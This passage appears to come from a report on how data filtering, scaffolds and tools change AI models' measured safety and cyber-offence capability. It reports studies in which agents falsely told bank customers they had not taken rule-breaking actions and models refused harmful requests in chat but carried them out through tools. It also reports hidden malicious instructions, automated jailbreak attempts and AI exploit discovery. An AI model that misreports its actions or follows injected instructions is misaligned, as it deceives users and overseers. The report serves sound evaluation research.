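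Much of cyber offence depends on general programming skill, and Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3.1 Pro provides an unusually direct test of whether a developer can filter out hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot AI expanded its later training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

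Moonshot then compared the filtered model it released with a version trained on the unfiltered data. Both had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered one solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but an attacker with the filtered weights would still succeed at most of the tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.

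Moonshot measured only the two scores with documents in the two-by-two test, because every model received the program's source code and a short hint. These gave the models some of the missing facts about each flaw at run time, so the models mainly needed the skill to use them. A test without the code and hint might have shown a larger effect from filtering, but it would have been less realistic, since attackers can also read the Linux kernel's source code.

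The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pre-training was already in the weights. Filtering from the start might have reduced the score further. But finding and repairing a memory error takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, so removing enough data to make a model bad at exploiting vulnerabilities could also make it bad at fixing them. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive cyber skills as an open question.

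## How much a scaffold changes measured safety

Unlike filtering the training data, adding a scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged. But it can change the question that reaches the model, how often the software calls the model, and which tools the model can use. To measure the effect on safety, an evaluator keeps the weights fixed, asks the model the same questions directly and through several scaffolds, and compares the scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with six models and 60,112 scored answers.

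### The tests and the scaffolds

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, all in their February 2026 versions. Gringras preregistered the study, which means filing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. There were four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should choose "unknown" and not a stereotype.
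- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether a model prefers the truth to a popular misconception.
- The sycophancy test (500 questions) describes a user's views and then asks for an opinion. A model scores well if it doesn't simply agree with the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests together) mix 125 harmful requests with 375 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. A model should refuse the harmful requests and answer the others.

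BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, so a program could score them. For XSTest and OR-Bench, another language model judged the responses.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

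The table shows how far each scaffold moved the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 68.6% under map-reduce. That is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

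### Testing for equivalence

Gringras wanted to know whether ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold changed measured safety enough to matter. An ordinary significance test can't answer this, because it can detect a trivial difference in tens of thousands of answers and miss a serious one in a few dozen.

In an equivalence test, the evaluator chooses in advance a margin within which a difference would be too small to affect a decision. Gringras chose two percentage points in either direction. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions and declares them equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval was −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals lie inside the margin but exclude zero, so both scaffolds had a small but detectable effect on the average score.

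The multi-agent average is small partly because larger effects cancelled out. The scaffold helped on TruthfulQA and hurt on BBQ, where the critic's instructions to look for bias may have made the models too cautious. Accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. Whether this is a loss of safety is debatable, since the models mostly became worse at reading and slightly better at avoiding stereotypes.

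Only four of the twelve combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test. The combination of map-reduce and the sycophancy benchmark narrowly failed, with an average change of 0.2 points and an interval from −1.5 to +2.1. Gringras found no significant effect for this combination but could not rule out one slightly larger than the equivalence margin.

### How map-reduce changed the question

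Map-reduce did the most damage on two of the multiple-choice tests, and Gringras found part of the reason by recording the input to each call. Of 150 questions entering the scaffold, 75 contained recognisable answer options. Almost none of the sub-questions did, with options appearing in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were answering open-ended questions, often without knowing the choices. The final call saw the original question and its options, but it had to choose among them using the workers' answers.

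Gringras tested whether the missing options mattered by restoring them for the workers on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when used directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, which recovers 91% of the loss. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered about 65%, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The restored version also told the workers to consider the options, so the extra instruction may have helped. Even so, this is good evidence that much of the loss for several models came from a change in the question rather than a change in their tendency to behave safely.

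Gringras also measured how much the format of a question matters by itself. Five models answered 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format can change which model looks safer. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.6 with multiple-choice questions (57.1% to 42.1%) but worse with open-ended ones (60.0% to 75.0%). Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

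The format results do not fully explain the map-reduce losses, because open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA while map-reduce lowered them. The losses seem to come from answering one question and then having to fit the result to another. Using several calls is not enough to cause them, since the overall score hardly changed when Gringras gave three workers the full question and combined their answers.

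The wording inside a scaffold can matter as much as its structure. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral. Two products with "multi-agent" scaffolds may therefore score quite differently on safety even if they use the same weights.

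### Why the average misleads

On the sycophancy test, the map-reduce scaffold had almost no effect on average. But Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Both models answered the same questions through the same scaffold, so this is an interaction in which the scaffold's effect depends on the model's weights.

One possible reason is that the models wrote different sub-questions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Answers tended to be more sycophantic when the sub-questions included this information. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, so it may not be the cause.

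Llama's gain may not be a real improvement either. If one option matches the user's view, a model choosing at random would avoid it at least half the time. A scaffold could therefore raise a score of 11% just by making the question harder to understand.

Across the whole study, scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in the results and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Scaffold type can explain this little even when one scaffold causes an extra failure in every 14 questions, because most of the variation is between individual answers. Suppose each safe answer counts as 100 and each unsafe one as 0. With about 74% of answers safe, the variance of individual answers is roughly 1,940. The average scores for direct use and the three scaffolds were 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6, and the variance of those four averages is only 8.6, or 0.4% of the total. (Gringras's 0.5% comes from a fuller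 calculation.)

The 0.5% also covers only each scaffold's average effect. If a scaffold made half the models 20 points safer and the other half 20 points less safe, its share would be zero. Gringras counts such interactions separately, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained another 1.5%. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations were 47.5 points apart.

The 15.1% for benchmarks mainly reflects how differently the tests define and measure safety. When used directly, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of BBQ questions but only 33.8% of sycophancy questions. The sum of the four scores depends heavily on which tests it includes. Gringras estimated how reliably such a combined score would separate the models if the tests and scaffolds changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too uncertain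 to base a deployment decision on.

### What these tests leave out

Bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal are proxies for safety, and none of them measures whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The combined score can also hide the failures that matter most for misuse. Map-reduce improved the XSTest and OR-Bench score largely by making some models refuse fewer harmless requests, but it also lowered Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests from 94.4% to 83.2%.

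The scaffolds were simple too. ReAct had a calculator, a notepad and a tool that searched only the prompt, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of runs. ReAct's small average effect is therefore weak evidence about how an agent that can browse the web or run code would behave.

Gringras also had a conflict of interest, having built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Choices about prompts or how to read answers could have favoured it. The main finding still holds when Opus is left out, though the map-reduce effect falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points and the small average effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Gringras released the code and recommends that another team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

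### Harmful requests and agents

Studies closer to misuse have found larger effects. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four OpenAI models 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic. They tested each model alone and inside five scaffolds built for scientific work. The table shows the share of plainly worded requests that got at least one harmful answer in three attempts.

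| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

The scaffold's effect depended on the model. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72% but left GPT-6-Luna's at 4%. Testing GPT-5.2 alone or in STELLA would have missed the problem with DrugAgent.

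These rates probably overstate the practical danger, because another language model judged the answers and no chemist checked whether they were correct. DrugAgent also cut GPT-5.2's score on a set of hard science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of the "harmful" answers may have been wrong. GPT-6-Luna's steady result is only partly reassuring, because its rate of explicit refusals fell from 46% to 9% inside DrugAgent. Something other than an open refusal must often have kept its answers from counting as harmful. Lee and colleagues could not determine which parts of the scaffolds caused the changes.

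Access to tools is one likely reason that scaffolds change measured safety. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three fairly small open-weight models on the same harmful tasks under several conditions. Rewording the tasks for an agent hardly changed how often the models refused. They refused less often when given the tools for the task, and even less often in a setting that called for action. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models sometimes refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they could call a tool. In the worst cases, they did this with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

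Scaffolds sometimes have smaller effects on agents. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, testing each in five scaffolds on the same 156 cases. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. For one Qwen model, however, it fell from 93.6% to 82.1% when the agent had to search for the bank's rules and no longer had a second copy of the model reviewing its actions. For one DeepSeek model, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The evidence that the effect differs between models was suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.07). Huyut also cites Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), whose *SABER* benchmark found nearly identical rates of harmful violations by coding agents in three frameworks.

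The bank study also shows why evaluators should score what an agent does as well as what it writes. In 26% of the cases where an agent broke a rule, it falsely told the customer that it had not taken the action. Someone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

### Designing the comparison

An evaluator claiming that a scaffold leaves safety unchanged needs an equivalence margin suited to the harm being measured. A margin of two percentage points may be reasonable when about a quarter of answers are unsafe, but if a model gives harmful answers to only 2% of dangerous requests, the same margin would allow that rate to almost double. A small test also cannot support a narrow margin. With 50 requests, one answer changes the rate by two points, and even if none of the 50 results changed, the scaffold might still change almost 6% of results across a larger set of similar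 requests.

The evaluator should also use the same items in every configuration and compare the results item by item, because many individual results can change while the totals stay similar. Gringras included a control test of facts about AI on which map-reduce lowered the score by 0.8 points, yet 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases of ordinary agent tasks in two scaffolds. The model succeeded only in the first scaffold on 75 cases and only in the second on 59, so the totals differed by 16 cases although the outcomes differed on 134. Recording the input to every call would show whether the items were still the same when they reached the model.

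The effect of a scaffold depends on the model, so each combination needs its own test. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carried out malicious instructions hidden in files and messages. GLM-5.2 did so in 12.6% of runs in the Nanobot scaffold and 54.7% in the OpenClaw scaffold. The figures for MiniMax M3 were 26.8% and 31.2%. GLM-5.2 was therefore safer than MiniMax M3 in Nanobot but more dangerous in OpenClaw.

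A company that hosts a model can test the few scaffolds it uses and repeat the tests when it changes one. A developer that publishes weights can test several common scaffolds, including some that split up questions or give the model tools, and report the worst result for each harm alongside the average. These results would help businesses estimate how well the model's refusals will hold in their own products. They are less relevant to an attacker who has already trained the refusals away and would use a scaffold mainly to make the model more capable.

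## How much of a dangerous capability comes from the scaffold

An attacker who has removed a model's refusals still has to get the model to do useful work. In cyber offence, a scaffold can help by choosing which files the model reads, running the code it writes and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Cyber offence is a convenient test case because software can check many of the results.

Evaluators have two ways to estimate how much the weights and the scaffold each contribute to a dangerous capability. In a scaffold comparison, they run the same weights in several scaffolds to estimate how much someone who already has the weights would gain from better software. In a model comparison, they run several models in the same scaffold to estimate how much someone who already has the software would gain from better weights.

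### Both comparisons on one program

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) made both comparisons in a search for security flaws in a real program. The flaws were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The scaffold was DeepSec, a public tool that picks out suspicious files, has a model investigate them and then has the same model recheck its findings. The researchers merged duplicate reports and reviewed the rest.

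The model comparison covered 24 configurations. The average number of confirmed flaws per run ranged from 11.5 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to 121 for GLM-5.3. The scaffold varied slightly because DeepSec called different models through different agent programs, such as Codex and mini-SWE. Some of the tenfold range may come from those programs.

For the scaffold comparison, the researchers chose four models and varied the input DeepSec gave them. The minimal prompt was only a request to find security flaws. The detailed prompt added a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. A further version added a map of the code, made with the analysis tool CodeQL, that showed which functions call each other and where data flows. The table gives the average number of confirmed flaws per run.

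| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small, open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-range, open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, low-cost) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained little from either the detailed prompt or the map. When Galea Curmi and Wilde weighted the flaws by severity, switching from the minimal prompt to the detailed prompt with the map raised Gemma's score by 86%, GLM's by 36%, Composer's by 20% and GPT-5.5's by 2%. But the map helped only Gemma. The other three models found more flaws with the detailed prompt alone than with the prompt and map together.

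As with OpenAI's AutoReview safeguard, no single percentage gives the scaffold's share. Testing found 56 more flaws with GPT-5.5 and the detailed prompt than with GLM-5.1 and the minimal one. If an evaluator improves the prompt first and then changes the model, the prompt raises the number of flaws found by 41 and the model raises it by 15. In the opposite order, the model raises it by 49.5 and the prompt by 6.5. The prompt therefore accounts for 73% of the improvement when it is changed first and 12% when it is changed second. An evaluator should report the scores for all four combinations of model and prompt.

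The scaffold also affects how far behind an open-weight model seems. GLM-5.1 found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt, but 83% as many with the detailed one. A developer that tested GLM-5.1 only with the minimal prompt would have greatly underestimated it.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only twice, and a model's score with the minimal prompt could change by a third between runs. Along with GLM-5.1's gain, its share of false reports rose from 13.3% to 28.4% and the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71, so the detailed prompt may have helped partly by making the model do more work. On 21 files from other programs, the code map helped each model find only one or two more known flaws.

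### Eight models and one isolated flaw

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. Anthropic said Mythos had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system without human help. The security company AISLE then tested whether much weaker models could recognise the same flaw.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the experiment. AISLE gave eight models the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which data came from the network, and asked them to assess it. Most of the models were small or open-weight. Each had one attempt and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

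A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, although Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but labeled the OpenBSD code secure. Fort calls this uneven pattern "jagged" and concludes that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system around the model.

Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system, so the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It published the models' full answers, so others can check them. But the FreeBSD experiment compared models after a person had already done the searching. It showed that many models could do one step of the work, without measuring what a scaffold adds.

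### The repaired code

A critic, Chase Brower, soon gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested seven of the models on both the flawed and repaired versions. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised that the repaired code was safe |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
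| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Together, the models were right in all 20 tests of the flawed code but only 6 of 19 tests of the repaired code. A program that called every function flawed would also have scored 20 out of 20 on the flawed code, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weak evidence that the models could tell flawed code from repaired code. Fort accepts that the prompt probably encouraged the models to report a flaw, and argues that the errors show why the surrounding system has to check a model's findings.

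False alarms become a much bigger problem when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed. A model that catches every flaw but wrongly flags 13 out of every 19 safe functions would produce 10 real findings and about 6,800 false ones. Most ordinary functions are probably easier to recognize as safe than recently repaired ones, but even a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave about 100 false findings for the 10 real ones.

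### What isolating the code hides

Mythos had to find the flawed function before analysing it, whereas AISLE gave its models the function and, in some tests, also hinted at the kind of error to consider. Fort therefore describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Fort adds that a good scaffold would narrow the search in a similar way, which is plausible, but AISLE's experiment did not test it.

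Other work suggests that finding the flaw is a large part of the difficulty. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a scaffold that tries to produce working exploits for web applications and confirms them by their effects. It succeeded against 4 of 25 applications when it had to find the flaws itself, and against 10 when the researchers provided their locations. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests several combinations of models and scaffolds, also found that agents had more trouble discovering flaws than repairing them. An evaluator who isolates the relevant code for a model may therefore greatly overestimate how much of an attack the model can carry out.

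APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) offers better evidence for AISLE's view. A security researcher built a search workflow on an open-source framework and reported reproducing the showcased findings with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Those flaws were already public, so reproducing them was easier than discovering them. But the researcher also reported finding new flaws in widely used software, which the models could not have known from Anthropic's announcement. Like AISLE, the researcher was assessing their own system.

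### The evidence from Mythos

Anthropic's results suggest a larger role for the weights. As Fort describes it, the company used a fairly simple scaffold, similar to those AISLE and others had already built. The scaffold ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, let the model form and test hypotheses, and checked the results. Anthropic reported that Mythos, using this scaffold, found thousands of previously unknown flaws and turned some into sophisticated exploits.

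The models AISLE tested did less well on exploits. When AISLE asked them how to get around a practical limit that Mythos had overcome, none proposed Mythos's solution. Several suggested alternatives, but AISLE did not test whether these worked. Fort accepts that models like Mythos may pull ahead in this kind of engineering, but expects the difference would shrink if weaker models had tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. AISI says the two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. A scaffold alone is unlikely to explain two such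 jumps in models from different companies.

AISLE's and Anthropic's findings are compatible. Many models can recognise a simple flaw once someone has found the right function, but far fewer can search a large program, build an exploit and carry out a long attack. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos at first so that defenders could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. The value of that delay depends mainly on how soon other models can do everything from the search to the attack.

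### A pipeline that hardly needed its model

Riegler and colleagues compared scaffolds using a very small model, with 1.2 billion weights, that runs on a laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate security flaws. It also included safe uses of risky functions, to expose tools that only search for suspicious words.

In the "assisted" condition, several copies of the model worked in a pipeline with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. In the "autonomous" condition, the researchers switched off the handmade parts. They counted a flaw only if the model pointed to the right line of code or wrote an input that made the program crash.

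The assisted pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes. On its own, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and could not trigger a crash for any of them. Both tests used the same model and program, so the difference came from the rest of the pipeline and partly from the stricter way of counting.

The researchers also recorded which part of the pipeline found each flaw. Pattern matching and the handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine. The model was credited with one, which a part of the pipeline that did not use a language model had also found. The study did not run the pipeline without the model, which would have been a useful control and would probably have found all or nearly all nine flaws.

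A scaffold can raise a score by helping the model use abilities it already has, as the detailed prompt seems to have done for GLM-5.1, or by doing the work itself, as in this pipeline. In the second case, withholding the weights would hardly slow an attacker, because conventional tools would find the same flaws.

The experiment is a case study of one small program. Riegler and colleagues improved the pipeline over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. An early version reported a perfect score because it read the names of the flaws in the program's comments. The researchers did not test larger models, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models.

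### The case for separate figures

Riegler and colleagues argue that evaluators should not report the combined score of a model and its scaffold as a measurement of the model. Anyone using the result to restrict, buy or certify a model needs to know which component produced it. A single figure could lead a regulator to restrict a weak model because of what its tools can do. It could also hide a strong model's ability if the evaluator used a poor scaffold.

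They also want developers to present their capability results as lower bounds, publish their test conditions, and make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities before releasing its weights.

A developer cannot test every scaffold that others will build, so Riegler and colleagues propose requiring scaffold builders to assess the systems they assemble. They find no clear place for these builders in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used in the original training, and building a scaffold uses no training computing. The proposed requirement would apply to evaluators and companies that report or rely on capability figures, and they do not expect attackers to comply with it.

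Separate figures are useful only if the score measures the right thing. In another experiment, the researchers used copies of the small model to generate 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. A language model judged 40% of the attempts on Claude successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful instructions. Human review lowered GPT-4o's rate from 60.9% to 45.8%. The judge had often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. Evaluators who used such a judge to compare scaffolds might rate the one that produced the neatest refusals as the most effective at getting harmful answers.

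### Searching for a better scaffold

For evidence about larger models, Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a program that designs scaffolds automatically. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) present it in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*. AgentFlow proposes a scaffold of several agents, each with its own role, prompt and tools. It runs the scaffold, uses error messages and other signals to work out why attempts failed, and revises the design.

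*Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, quotes the paper's claim that changing the scaffold around a fixed model can move the pass rate on TerminalBench-2 from 20% to 80%, the fourfold range that Riegler and colleagues cite. TerminalBench-2 consists of 89 long, general technical tasks at the command line, so the range is only indirect evidence about cyber offence.

AgentFlow's own search produced a smaller change. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the fixed model, it raised the pass rate from 35.2% to 84.3%, about 2.4 times the starting rate. Changes to the prompts contributed most to this gain. The final score was 51.8% when AgentFlow could not change the prompts, 71.9% when it could not change the tools, and 76.4% when it could not change how the agents were organised.

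Scores vary even less on Wizwand's leaderboard *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, which lists AgentFlow's final scaffold and ten others, all using Opus 4.6. They range from 60.9% to 84.3%, so the best score is only 1.4 times the worst, although the best scaffold fails 15.7% of the time and the worst 39.1%. The fourfold figure therefore reflects the difference between a poor scaffold and an excellent one more than the differences among good ones.

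Some comparisons have found even smaller differences. On the leaderboard for a later version of Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.1% in one scaffold and 80.4% in another, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and 78.2%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two other models in three open-source scaffolds and found that pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so an attacker with a fixed budget could get much more done with an efficient scaffold, even if the pass rates were similar.

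AgentFlow's gain may also be partly specific to the benchmark, because the search scored candidate scaffolds by their pass rate on the benchmark's tasks. *MetaVul* (2026) reduces this problem by searching for scaffolds on one set of code, then testing the best ones on code and models that were not used in the search.

Liu and colleagues also tried AgentFlow on a real target, Google's Chrome browser. Using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, it found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical. According to Riegler and colleagues, the search ran on 192 graphics processors for a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours. A well-resourced team can therefore get serious results from open weights, but we can't tell from this test how many of the flaws a simpler scaffold would have found.

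### The open-weight lag on short and long tasks

AISI's July 2026 study compared models. Its main result, covered in the earlier discussion of safeguards, was that the leading open-weight models lagged comparable closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The lag varied by type of task.

The 70 shorter tasks each tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program without its source code. They ranged from tasks for people with some technical background to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

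The longer test was the 32-step network attack that Mythos had already completed in some attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the results over ten runs for most models.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
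| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Models that perform similarly on short tasks can perform very differently on a long attack, because every step is another chance to fail. If a model must pass 32 equally hard steps without retries, a 99% chance of passing each step gives it a 72% chance of finishing, while a 95% chance gives it only 19%. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry, but an evaluator cannot infer success in a full attack from short tasks alone.

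GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a cyber skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. Testing GLM-5.2 in a scaffold that keeps better track of its plan and earlier results could help distinguish the two. If it then got past step 11, the problem was probably planning, and other people could fix it without changing the weights.

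AISI's post gives the token limits but does not describe the scaffold. It also says that AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models. If the scaffold suited the closed models better, part of the measured lag came from the scaffold. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that GLM-5.1 improved greatly with a more detailed prompt, which suggests that the lack of tuning could matter, although they tested a different model on a different task.

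The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, 71 runs would give a 76% chance of at least one success. But if the model always failed at the same step, the extra runs would not help. Evaluators should compare models at equal cost as well as at equal token counts.

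Real attacks would also be harder than those in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are better for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks on well-defended companies would succeed.

### What public scaffolds mean for a release

Anyone can download DeepSec and use it with new weights on the day they come out. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that attackers already have the best public scaffolds. Let *C*(*w*, *s*) be the capability of weights *w* in scaffold *s*. For each set of weights, the evaluator finds the scaffold that gives the highest score. The capability added by the release is then:

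max *C*(new weights, *s*) − max *C*(existing weights, *s*)

If the result is negative, the release adds nothing. The formula compares two models, each with the scaffold that suits it best, because using the same scaffold for both could favour one of them.

Suppose Gemma-4-31B were the best open-weight model available and a developer wanted to release GLM-5.1. In the DeepSec results, GLM-5.1 found 17.5 more flaws per run than Gemma-4-31B with the minimal prompt, and 46 more when each model used its best version of the scaffold. Testing with only the minimal prompt would miss more than half of the increase.

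Good scaffolds can also reduce how much capability a new release adds, because they can narrow the gap between new weights and those already public without further training. If GLM-5.1 were already public and another developer released weights as capable as GPT-5.5's, the new weights would add 49.5 flaws per run with the minimal prompt, but only 19.5 with the best scaffold tested for each model.

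The formula leaves out what attackers could gain by using several models together. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 different security flaws across all 24 configurations. The most successful configuration found only 60% of them in two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by just one model. New weights can therefore help attackers find more flaws even if an existing model scores higher.

Comparing scaffolds helps developers judge how long a release assessment will remain valid. If several good scaffolds give similar results, a new one may not change them much. If each improvement still brings a large gain, the developer should expect other people to get more from the weights than its own tests did, and should leave a wider safety margin before publishing them. People who publish scaffolds also have reason to test them with the strongest open-weight models, since a better scaffold can make weights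 that are already public more dangerous.

A large contribution from the scaffold is therefore a good argument for releasing weights only if the scaffold could do the same work with existing weights, or with no model at all, as Riegler and colleagues' pipeline probably could. When a public scaffold needs strong weights to carry out an attack, attackers have the scaffold but still lack the weights.

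## Measuring what each safeguard contributes

How much a safeguard contributes depends on which other safeguards are present. An evaluator can send the same harmful requests to a model in four configurations and record how often it gives a harmful answer in each. The evaluator creates the versions without refusals by training the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

| Configuration | Harmful answers |
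|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% |
| Refusal training only | 20% |
| Filter only | 20% |
| Refusal training and filter | 5% |

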